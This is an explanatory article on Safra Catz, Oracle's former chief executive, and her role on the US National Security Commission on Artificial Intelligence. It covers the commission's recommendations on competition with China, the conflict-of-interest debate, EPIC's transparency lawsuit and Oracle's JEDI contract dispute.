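# Safra Catz on AI, national security and US-China technology competition

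## Who is Safra Catz, and how did she come to advise the US government on AI?

Safra Catz is an Israeli-American business executive who led the software company Oracle from 2014 to September 2025, at first jointly and later alone, and is now its executive vice chair. She was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to outpace China in AI. Few of Catz's own statements on the subject are on record, so the evidence of her views comes mostly from the offices she held, the commission's papers and Oracle's conduct. A conclusion signed by 15 people, or a contract that Oracle wanted, is weaker evidence of her opinions than a speech would be.

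### Oracle and Catz's career

Oracle became known for its database software, which organisations use to store records that many people can search and change at once. Banks and tax offices typically keep their accounts and files in such databases. Moving these records to a competitor's product is slow and risky, so customers tend to stay. Oracle also sells programs for accounting, personnel and supply chains. More recently it has moved into cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power in a supplier's data centres instead of buying their own machines. It entered the market for basic cloud services late, around 2014, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the three largest providers.

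Governments matter to a company like Oracle mainly as customers. Ministries and armed forces keep enormous collections of records and buy computing on a scale that few private firms match. Under Catz, Oracle sought the JEDI contract, through which the Pentagon planned to buy cloud computing from a single supplier. Governments also make rules, such as which foreign buyers may have advanced chips and who may own an app like TikTok. During the pandemic, Oracle representatives exchanged emails with senior federal health officials while the company was building a system to track coronavirus treatments, according to American Oversight, a group that publishes government records. Fortune (2017) remarked that Oracle, like the rest of its industry, was not shy about using "political muscle", and expected the company's influence to grow under President Trump, partly because of Catz.

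Catz has a business degree and a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania. She joined the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette in 1986, and was a managing director there from February 1997 to March 1999, according to a biography in the organisational papers that NSCAI (2020) released. She moved to Oracle in April 1999, joined its board in 2001, and later served as president and as chief financial officer. Catz and Mark Hurd became joint chief executives in 2014, when the co-founder Larry Ellison gave up the job. Fortune (2016) described her as one of Ellison's longest-serving lieutenants, known to some as his "enforcer". After Hurd died in October 2019, Catz was the sole chief executive. In September 2025 Oracle named Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia as chief executives, and Catz became executive vice chair of the board, as AM 590 The Answer reported in *Oracle names Magouyrk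 and Sicilia as CEOs*.

### Public offices

Her advisory work for the federal government began after the 2016 election. She met Trump that November and in December joined his transition team, which prepared the new administration's appointments and policies, while staying at Oracle. Fortune reported the move in *This Is the Latest Tech CEO to Join Donald Trump's Transition Team* (2016). Press reports at the time named her as a possible director of national intelligence or trade representative, and in 2018 as a possible national security adviser, but she took none of these posts.

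Her later appointments came under presidents of both parties. In March 2022 Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's secretary of homeland security, appointed her to the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the secretary. She is also a trustee of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that supports the US national security agencies.

In March 2026 Trump appointed Catz to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a White House panel of outside volunteers. He had re-established the council in January 2025 through an executive order that used the language of national security. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a passage from the order on the need for the United States to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The council's announced topics include what new technologies will mean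 for American workers. David Sacks, who co-chairs it with Michael Kratsios, added the aim of ensuring America wins in AI.

Twelve of the first 13 members came from business, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and both Catz and Ellison of Oracle. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. In Trump's first term, by contrast, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The council can have up to 24 members, so further appointments could shift the balance. Neither Goldman nor Taylor quoted Catz.

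The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government, argues that the council lets members such as Catz and Ellison "freely lobby on behalf of the tech industry's interests" in meetings with the president. This objection is to the council's design and would apply to almost any executive who is a member, so it isn't evidence of what Catz has done with her seat.

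### How Congress set up the commission

Catz's appointment to the NSCAI was earlier and more formal. Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. The commission was to consider how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet its security and defence needs. Congress told it to examine competitiveness, research spending, the workforce, foreign investment, shared data, ethics, and the risks of military AI, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation. The list also included how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage", so the goal of staying ahead came from Congress rather than from Catz or any other commissioner.

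Members served for the life of the commission, which could only make recommendations. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member apiece, for a total of 12. The secretary of defence chose two more and the secretary of commerce one. The nominations in the table come from NSCAI's published list, and the members' posts as of March 2019 come from a press release in EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020).

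| Member | Post in March 2019 | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Center for a New American Security | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
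| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society Foundation fellow | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Kenneth Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
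| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross, Commerce Department |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, Defense Department |
| Jason Matheny | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant, former Army acquisition chief | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
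| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, Defense Department |

Nunes, a California Republican who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, named Catz on 15 November 2018. In its announcement, the committee listed her posts at Oracle and her seats on the boards of Disney and, earlier, the bank HSBC, but gave no reason for the choice. Horvitz, Moore and Chien were AI researchers, while Catz had a background in business and law and could offer long experience of running a large technology supplier.

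### Working group 2

The commission first met on 11 March 2019. Its members decided to meet as a full commission every other month and to divide the detailed work among four working groups. Catz chaired working group 2, whose other members were Ford, McFarland, Jassy and Chien. The group studied how the government could adopt AI for national security "at speed and scale", and what it would have to change in its policies and organisation to do so.

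Much of what is publicly known about Catz's role on the commission comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that sued for the commission's records. In November 2020 the commission handed over 27 emails that Catz had sent between 15 April and 8 September 2019, and it released more records in February 2021. The 27 emails contain little information, and most of what Catz argued in meetings is lost. The emails cover less than five months of a commission that lasted until October 2021, and many of her replies are two or three words long. The commission also blacked out names and most of the substance in the messages staff had sent her, including the main points her group was due to present in May 2019. The search didn't cover all the records because EPIC had agreed to narrow its request, and in its last batch NSCAI (2021) withheld four records in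 full and referred five others to another agency.

Catz's surviving emails (2019) show the routine of a busy chair with a staff to prepare her. The group first met on 26 April. Staff arranged to "read in" Catz and McFarland that morning, which means giving them access to particular categories of secret information, before a briefing by the intelligence agencies. The briefing book, which NSCAI released in 2020, contained the Pentagon's AI strategy, a summary of the National Defense Strategy and the intelligence agencies' own plan for AI. Afterwards Catz wrote to the group and invited members who had missed the meeting to comment on the plan. In May staff drafted talking points for her report to the full commission, and she answered "Looks good". They then drafted a press release that quoted her on the urgency of the work, and she replied "That's fine". The exchange does not show whether staff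 took the quotation from her remarks at the previous day's meeting or wrote it for her.

Catz made her clearest substantive request on 22 May, when she asked for another session with someone who had briefed the full commission on 20 May. A staff member asked what it should cover, and Catz said she wanted the whole working group there, with "more a focus on what they know about China AI". The name is blacked out, but the briefers on 20 May came from the White House science office, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, so the person probably belonged to one of these.

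The group next met on 11 June at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps for the military and the intelligence agencies. Jassy's office had asked for another date, but Catz called two of the alternatives "a non-starter" and ruled out a third because of a board commitment at the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The date stood, and Jassy missed the meeting. The agency hosted the group all day, and the plan included its morning intelligence briefing and a tour of its operations centre. Staff also sent the members a framework, adapted from the work of Robert Grossman at the University of Chicago, for judging how ready each government department was to adopt AI. Catz wrote that she would need to "think about it for a while to fully understand it".

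One of her requests can be traced to a result. On 12 July she asked for more time with a briefer from the Defense Department's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, who had been "quite rushed" at the full meeting the day before. She suggested using the next working group session, and the office's research on strategic competitors was on the programme in September. So she had some say over what her colleagues heard, and on at least one of these two occasions she used it to ask about China.

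Other evidence of that interest is weaker. In June she forwarded a news story about European mobile traffic passing through China Telecom, and in August she thanked a former official for a long digest of articles hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Her thanks don't show that she agreed with the articles, and anyone chairing a group on national security would be expected to read about China.

On 19 August, Catz sent staff her comments on a draft called "NSCAI Framework Beliefs". She described them as mostly reordering and small edits, and added "Feel free to ignore". The marked-up draft might reveal more about her thinking than any other document, but it is missing from the released file, where the page numbers jump by 14 at this point.

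Catz chaired the group's meeting at the Pentagon on 9 September. Work explained the Third Offset Strategy, an earlier Pentagon effort to counter rivals' military strength with new technology, and each of the armed services described its plans for AI. According to the staff's draft summary in NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020), the commissioners concluded that the United States could no longer take technological superiority for granted, that China and Russia both expected large strategic gains from AI, and that successful small projects would not lead to wider change unless senior leaders forced it. They also thought the Pentagon's purchasing system, built for hardware with long development times, was wrong for AI.

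They also proposed a minimum standard for adopting an AI system, which was that it should decide or respond faster than a human and just as accurately, with adequate assurances of reliability and safety. Once a system met that standard, they wanted a more "risk tolerant" attitude to using it. How strict the standard is depends on what counts as adequate, which the summary doesn't say. The staff didn't attribute any of these points to a particular commissioner, so they are positions the group reached under Catz's chairmanship, and the summary doesn't show which ones she pressed for. Staff were to work the group's research memo into the commission's interim report and send the members a draft by 27 September.

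## What did the commission recommend, and what has Catz herself said about AI?

The commission approved its final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), a reprint of the commission's press release. Two of Catz's colleagues abstained on particular chapters. Catz therefore endorsed the report as a whole, but her vote doesn't show which of its dozens of recommendations mattered most to her. The report has 756 pages in two parts, one on defence and one on technology competition.

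### The argument for urgency

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* argues that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. In a war, human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own, so even a country that wanted only to defend itself would need the technology. The commissioners thought the US military could lose its technical advantage within ten years if it adopted AI too slowly.

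The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's chapter on rivalry with China, is a little more guarded. The commissioners wrote there that most indexes still put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China stood "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States. Neither passage gives a numerical probability. American laboratories still release the most capable models, according to an Atlantic Council assessment, though their lead has narrowed. The commission's decade runs until 2031, so its forecast could still come true.

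The commissioners wrote that China's research papers, start-ups and 5G networks were a security concern only because a single-party authoritarian government runs the country. They also thought American and Chinese researchers and companies were too closely linked to separate without significant losses. They proposed "targeted disentanglement" in a few sensitive sectors, and a regular high-level dialogue with China on subjects such as climate change and the dangers of new technology.

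The commission recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as members of the armed forces having basic digital skills, and the computing systems and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. To get there, the Pentagon would have to give up some older weapons, change how it buys software and, by the end of 2021, design a common network for all the services. The commissioners expected AI to speed up finding and striking targets, a process in which data usually passed from a sensor through a series of people before anyone could fire.

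### The main recommendations

The commission thought nobody in the White House was in charge of technology as a whole. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the science office each handled part of it, and only the president and vice president could settle their disagreements. The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council that would write a national technology strategy. The vice president would chair it, and a new presidential assistant would run it from day to day. The commissioners denied that they wanted a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

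They also asked the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That schedule implies $2 billion in 2022 and $16 billion in 2025, so most of the growth would have come at the end. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) put the government's request for such research in 2020 at $973 million. Some of the new money would fund a National Technology Foundation, triple the number of AI research institutes, and provide computing power and data for researchers across the country to share.

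Schmidt and Work argued in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that without sharing, only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest advances. They called the $40 billion that the commission wanted for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared this investment to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money.

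Schmidt and Work considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to the government's use of AI. The commission proposed a digital service academy, a degree-granting university for future government technologists, and a civilian reserve of experts who could help part-time. To attract more foreign talent, the commissioners recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and offering one to everyone who completed a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university, according to VentureBeat. They also proposed new visas for entrepreneurs and for people working on emerging technologies.

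Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and that the United States no longer made any of that quality. The commission wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to have several advanced producers in the United States. Each generation of chips has smaller and more capable circuits. Schmidt and Work estimated that the plan would cost perhaps $35 billion.

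NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended "targeted" export controls to keep sensitive equipment from rivals and slow the growth of the rivals' own industries. The main target was chipmaking machinery. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to normally refuse licences to send China advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. For high-end AI chips, it proposed narrower controls, with limits and reporting rules to stop buyers from using the chips to violate human rights.

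The commissioners gave two reasons for this restraint. The parts of AI that matter most for security are also common in commerce, so broad controls could stifle American innovation. They also doubted that the government had the necessary expertise. A 2018 law told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed controls, and more than two years later it had not identified any under that provision.

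### Testing, civil liberties and weapons

The commission's case for testing was largely practical. The commissioners reasoned that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. To build what they called "justified confidence" in these systems, they proposed research on AI security, stronger testing at the Pentagon and a senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency. They also wanted staff in those agencies to be able to report irresponsible uses. This argument makes safety a condition of rapid adoption, and it works only if testers have the time and authority to stop a system that fails. The executive summary covers unreliable systems and accidental escalation, but it does not mention that very capable AI might escape human control.

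The commissioners were more openly worried about surveillance at home. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* describes how officials could use AI to combine scattered records and reveal a person's movements and habits, and how facial recognition makes more errors for women and people of colour. The commissioners conceded that police technology might be developing faster than the rules for its use. They asked for more openness about government AI, better ways for people to challenge decisions that affect them, and reports on the civil rights effects of new systems, but they declined to say exactly which uses the government should permit.

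Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to this. He accepted that the commission had recognised some of the dangers but told VentureBeat it "should have gone further" by insisting on civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military used the systems widely. They disagreed mostly about timing, since the commission wanted agencies to build safeguards while adopting AI quickly, and Toomey expected dangerous systems to be hard to remove once in place. The commission's own admission about police technology supports his point.

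The commission rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorised their use. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this, and saw little evidence that rivals had anything as strict. They also expected China and Russia to ignore a ban, and inspectors had no technical means of checking compliance. Many human rights and arms control advocates disagreed. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they believe fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war.

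The commissioners did, however, ask the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. AI could still be used for early warning and to check for false alarms. No one could verify the launch promise either, but the commissioners argued that it might help anyway. They described a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which mutual distrust leaves both sides worse off. A country that believes its rivals have kept humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. They admitted that this reasoning would fail with a government that trusted machines to carry out a launch order more than it trusted its own officers.

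### What became of the recommendations

Malloy (2021) reported in *Can the US win the AI race with China?* that 19 of the commission's recommendations were already law by late April 2021. Most probably came from the commission's earlier papers, since Congress could hardly have passed 19 measures in the eight weeks after the final report. In March 2020, the commissioners had begun issuing quarterly recommendations so that Congress could use them in that year's budget and defence bills. The larger and costlier ideas of 2021 had mixed results.

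Research funding fell furthest short of the commission's recommendations. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The commission's schedule required $16 billion. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, but CSIS argues that companies concentrate on late-stage research and products and underinvest in work whose benefits spread to everyone, such as making AI systems easier to understand.

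Congress did not double the number of green cards. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, found that the law on permanent residence had barely changed since 1990. The government still issued 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and most went to workers' spouses and children. Congress did fund chipmaking. It passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022, with about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had suggested.

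The government went further on export controls than the commission, which had not proposed a general ban on selling advanced chips to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of these chips and the equipment to make them, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, as Wilse-Samson describes in *High Technology Competition*.

The White House was slower to reorganise itself. In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission, wrote in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* that the country still had "no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage". A national AI plan followed in July 2025, when the Trump administration published a list of 103 actions. It described the plan as a "roadmap to win the race", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One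 Year* (2026). This is close to the commission's language, but that doesn't prove the commission inspired it.

The nuclear proposal also made some progress. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An analysis from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) treats human control as a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms talks with China.

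### Catz's own statements

Catz's earliest known public statement on AI as a commissioner is from May 2019, after the commission met in Cupertino, California. The draft press release in her emails quotes her as saying that "there is a race on, someone is running it, and we are still stretching". It adds that the country must get serious about AI as a national security priority. Staff may have written these words, and they don't identify who is running the race, but Catz asked for more on Chinese AI a day later.

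At the public meeting on 1 March 2021, Catz called the final report a "wake-up call", according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. According to the commission's press release, she asked the government to "break out of our traditional silos and work together". VentureBeat reported that she considered cooperation within the Pentagon, across the government and with allies critical, and wanted the government to lead. "There's so many important steps that have to be taken now," she said.

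These remarks are about how the government organises itself. Schmidt and Work offer a possible reason for this emphasis, writing that the commission's business leaders were the members most frustrated by slow progress in government because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Catz was one of those business leaders, but this is the chairmen's description of the group, not her own statement.

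Catz spoke at more length on 29 April 2021, at an online event held by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. David McCormick, then head of the investment firm Bridgewater, interviewed her and Robert Work together. In Malloy's account, Catz said that China's focused strategy had let it overtake the United States in areas such as facial recognition, and that America had to match it. She said US efforts "remain disparate, disconnected", and "there's no US national technology strategy even". The commissioners made the same complaint in their final report, describing American policy as a set of "disparate AI-related activities" with no strategy behind it. Catz was therefore presenting the commission's case, and her remarks are only modest evidence of a separate view, though they do show which part of a very long report she chose to emphasize.

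Work addressed other issues at the event. He advised limiting export controls and relaxing "Buy American" rules, both of which he said could alienate allies. He said he had thought about these problems since 2014 and had seen little progress, though he now sensed more urgency. Malloy does not report Catz's opinion on export controls. He attributes the description of the contest with China as "existential" to the two speakers together, and Hudson (2021), in *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI*, likewise attributes a call for "urgent action" to both.

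Catz gave her most personal answer when McCormick asked whether future generals and admirals would win promotion for their skill with AI. She imagined leaders who had harnessed it for the country's success, perhaps in "battles we won't even know about, battles averted", and in secret victories that had kept Americans safe. Her answer was hopeful, but the commission had also warned that AI-enabled weapons could start or widen a conflict by accident. Malloy's short summary includes nothing from Catz on that danger, or on regulation, jobs or loss of control over AI, but he selected only a few sentences from a longer conversation, so we can't infer her opinion from the omissions.

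## Did Oracle's business interests conflict with Catz's role on the commission?

Oracle sells cloud computing to the US government, and Catz helped write a report urging the government to spend far more on AI, much of which runs on rented cloud computers. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since her employer stood to gain from advice she helped give. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were in the same position. Five of the 15 commissioners had links to these four companies: Catz, Jassy, Horvitz, Moore and the chair, Schmidt, who was still advising Google's parent company when the commission began its work. No public evidence shows that Catz bent the commission's advice to suit Oracle or broke an ethics rule, although most of her working group's discussions were private.

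### The objection and the replies

Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). She objected that it was writing policy and legislation that could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, told Justin Hendrix of the website Tech Policy Press that people wrongly assume the commission was independent and free of conflicts. She described its members as basically current and former chief executives and senior managers of big technology companies. This overstates the case, because ten of the 15 came from elsewhere, including research institutes, think tanks and a university, though the five from big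 technology companies were a large bloc and included the chair.

When reporters raised the issue in March 2021, Horvitz said the commission had consulted civil society organisations and academics, according to Defense One. Chien, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory rather than a cloud company, argued that the country needed universities, traditional defence contractors, technology companies and small businesses to work together on AI. Both replies have some merit. Companies had built much of the technology the commission was studying, and a panel without them might have recommended things no supplier could deliver.

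Still, neither reply explains why the companies' executives needed votes. The commission received more than 100 briefings in its first year, and it could have heard from Oracle and Amazon as witnesses. The civil society groups that Horvitz mentioned could offer advice but not vote on the report. The best answer is that Congress wanted industry members on the commission. Newsio, in a repost of a CNBC investigation, describes the commission as an outside advisory group of industry participants "by design". If so, the politicians who chose the members are mostly responsible for any conflict, and Catz did nothing improper by accepting a seat.

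Federal ethics rules also generally let outside members of advisory committees work on matters that affect their employer only as one of a class, such as all sellers of cloud computing, but not on matters that have a special effect on their employer. Under this rule Catz could probably vote for the Pentagon to use more cloud computing, but she could not have helped it choose a supplier. The rule limits favouritism between companies but does little about advice that benefits the whole industry, which was what Whittaker complained about.

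The Office of Senator Warren (2022) argued, in a letter to the defence secretary about Schmidt, that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires the head of the responsible agency to check what interests the members hold. FACA requires many government advisory bodies to meet in public and publish their records. CNBC had found that Schmidt invested in an AI start-up five months after his appointment, but found no sign that he broke any rule.

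A letter from NSCAI (2020) confirms that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for every commissioner's financial and ethics disclosures. According to EPIC, Schmidt's ran to 38 pages, far more than his colleagues', and the commission withheld all of them. A disclosure form would matter less for Catz, since it was public knowledge that she ran Oracle and what Oracle sold.

### Who abstained

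VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. Horvitz told Defense One that he had stayed out of developing recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector to avoid a conflict or the appearance of one.

In Chapter 2 of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), "Foundations of Future Defense", the commissioners asked the Pentagon to build a department-wide digital system with cloud computing, data and software tools that any of the armed services could use. They also wanted the Pentagon to adopt commercial software faster and raise its spending on AI research to $8 billion a year by 2025. Chapter 11, on speeding up AI innovation, contains the plan for $32 billion a year in non-defence research, shared computing power for researchers around the country, and ways for the government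 to help create markets for new technology. Cloud companies could expect to sell much of the computing proposed in both chapters.

Oracle and Amazon had the same kind of stake in these chapters as Google and Microsoft. Yet neither VentureBeat nor Defense One reports that Catz or Jassy abstained, and the press release in Datanami calls the vote unanimous. News stories can leave out abstentions, so only the minutes of the 1 March meeting could confirm how the two voted. If Catz and Jassy did vote on both chapters, they applied a looser standard than two colleagues in nearly identical positions.

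Even a full set of abstentions would have had limited value, because the commissioners had by then spent two years hearing briefings and commenting on drafts. A member who abstains on the last day may already have shaped the text. Horvitz's account suggests that he withdrew earlier, at the drafting stage, which is a better safeguard.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

While the commission met in private, outsiders could hardly judge whether any commissioner was favouring an employer. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public. EPIC asked the Pentagon for records and access in February 2019, then asked the commission in September. Neither gave EPIC what it wanted, so it sued both, along with Schmidt, on 27 September 2019.

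EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and FACA. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) explains that FOIA lets people request an agency's existing records, while FACA requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers without waiting for a request. EPIC (2019) demanded all of this in its complaint, along with faster handling of its requests. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

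The government then argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission was not an "agency". McFadden rejected this on 3 December 2019. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to set up the commission. In the same law, Congress had exempted another temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, so it evidently could have exempted this one too. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes McFadden comparing the government, which had urged the court not to read FOIA literally, to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The commission began releasing records in January 2020.

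After losing on that point, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. Several earlier courts had said that no body could be both.

McFadden's answer, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), relied on two legal meanings of "agency". In general administrative law, an agency must have "substantial independent authority", which usually means the power to make binding decisions or strong investigative powers. In 1974 Congress widened the definition, for FOIA only, to cover executive bodies without such powers. The commission could not issue orders or compel anyone to testify, so it was an agency only under FOIA. The earlier courts had applied the narrower meaning, and their decisions did not stop a FOIA-only agency from also being an advisory committee.

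The commission fitted FACA's definition because Congress had created it to make recommendations to the president. The government objected that obeying both FACA and FOIA would be wasteful and might create contradictions. McFadden saw no real conflict. The commission would have to release old records on request and publish new ones as it went along, and FACA already incorporates FOIA's exemptions for sensitive material.

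As a fallback, the government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time staff, because FACA does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden disagreed because their jobs would end with the commission, they worked irregularly, and they all had "day jobs". Under his ruling, Catz was a temporary federal employee while she ran a company that sold to the government. FACA is meant for committees with members like her, whose advice the public may want to check against their other interests.

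McFadden ruled for EPIC under FACA on 1 June 2020. The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July and unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The two sides settled in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported, and the court dismissed the case. By then, only EPIC's legal fees were unresolved, according to EPIC (2021).

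The ruling on open meetings came too late to apply to the 2019 sessions of Catz's working group. This is unfortunate because Oracle was fighting the Pentagon in court over a very large contract during those months.

### The JEDI contract

The Pentagon invited bids for JEDI in July 2018. The chosen supplier would handle ordinary and secret military data and could earn up to $10 billion over ten years. Pentagon officials thought one supplier would be more secure and simpler to manage than several. Amazon was the favourite, partly because it had run a cloud service for the CIA for several years.

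Oracle protested on 6 August to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that hears complaints about federal contracts. The company argued that the Pentagon should use several suppliers, that some of the entry requirements were unfair, and that people with ties to Amazon had tainted the plans. One Pentagon employee, for example, had come from Amazon, worked on JEDI for about seven weeks in 2017, discussed a job at Amazon during that time, and then gone back.

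The GAO rejected the protest in November 2018. It found that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for its requirements and for wanting one supplier, and that the alleged conflicts of interest did not justify upholding the protest. Oracle sued in the Court of Federal Claims the next month, and Amazon joined the case on the government's side. In April 2019, while the lawsuit was under way, the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM from the competition, which left Amazon and Microsoft.

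Judge Eric Bruggink agreed with Oracle in July 2019 that the Pentagon's legal justification for using a single supplier was flawed. The exception it relied on required fixed prices, and JEDI allowed for new services whose prices nobody could know yet. Oracle still lost the case because it had failed an entry requirement. Bidders needed at least three existing data centres in the United States, 150 miles or more apart, offering services with a particular federal security approval. Bruggink thought the Pentagon would have kept this requirement even if it had chosen several suppliers, so the legal error was not the reason Oracle missed out on the contract. He also decided that the Pentagon's contracting officer had properly investigated the conflicts of interest and could reasonably conclude that they had not affected the competition. An appeals court upheld his decision in September 2020, and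 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021.

Microsoft won the contract on 25 October 2019. Amazon then sued, claiming that President Trump had improperly influenced the choice out of hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, and in February 2020 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop work. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it gave a successor contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total. Oracle got a share of the work and the multi-vendor design it had wanted, though Amazon's lawsuit probably contributed more to this than Oracle's did.

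### The dinner with Trump

Catz also took Oracle's complaint to the president. Bloomberg News reported that she and the investor Peter Thiel dined with Trump at the White House in early April 2018, and that she told Trump the bidding seemed designed for Amazon to win. According to Bloomberg's sources, Trump said he wanted a fair competition and did not suggest he would step in. The White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, said the president was not involved in the process.

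In July 2019 Trump said publicly that several companies, including Oracle, had complained to him about the contract, and the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, began a review soon afterwards. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in April 2020 that the White House had not pressured the officials who chose Microsoft. But White House lawyers had limited what witnesses could say about conversations with the president's staff, so the inspector general could not rule out every form of influence.

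If Bloomberg's account is right, Catz was willing as Oracle's chief executive to use her access to the president on the company's behalf. But the dinner took place four months before Congress created the commission, so it is weak evidence of how she behaved as a commissioner.

### What the overlap shows

Oracle's fight over JEDI lasted for almost the whole of Catz's time on the commission.

| Date | JEDI | The commission |
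|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | The GAO rejects Oracle's protest (14th) | Nunes names Catz (15th) |
| April 2019 | The Pentagon eliminates Oracle (10th) | Working group 2 first meets (26th) |
| July 2019 | Bruggink rules against Oracle (12th) | The full commission meets (11th) |
| September 2019 | Oracle's appeal is under way | Working group 2 discusses Pentagon purchasing (9th) |
| March 2021 | Oracle is asking the Supreme Court to hear its case | The commissioners approve the final report (1st) |

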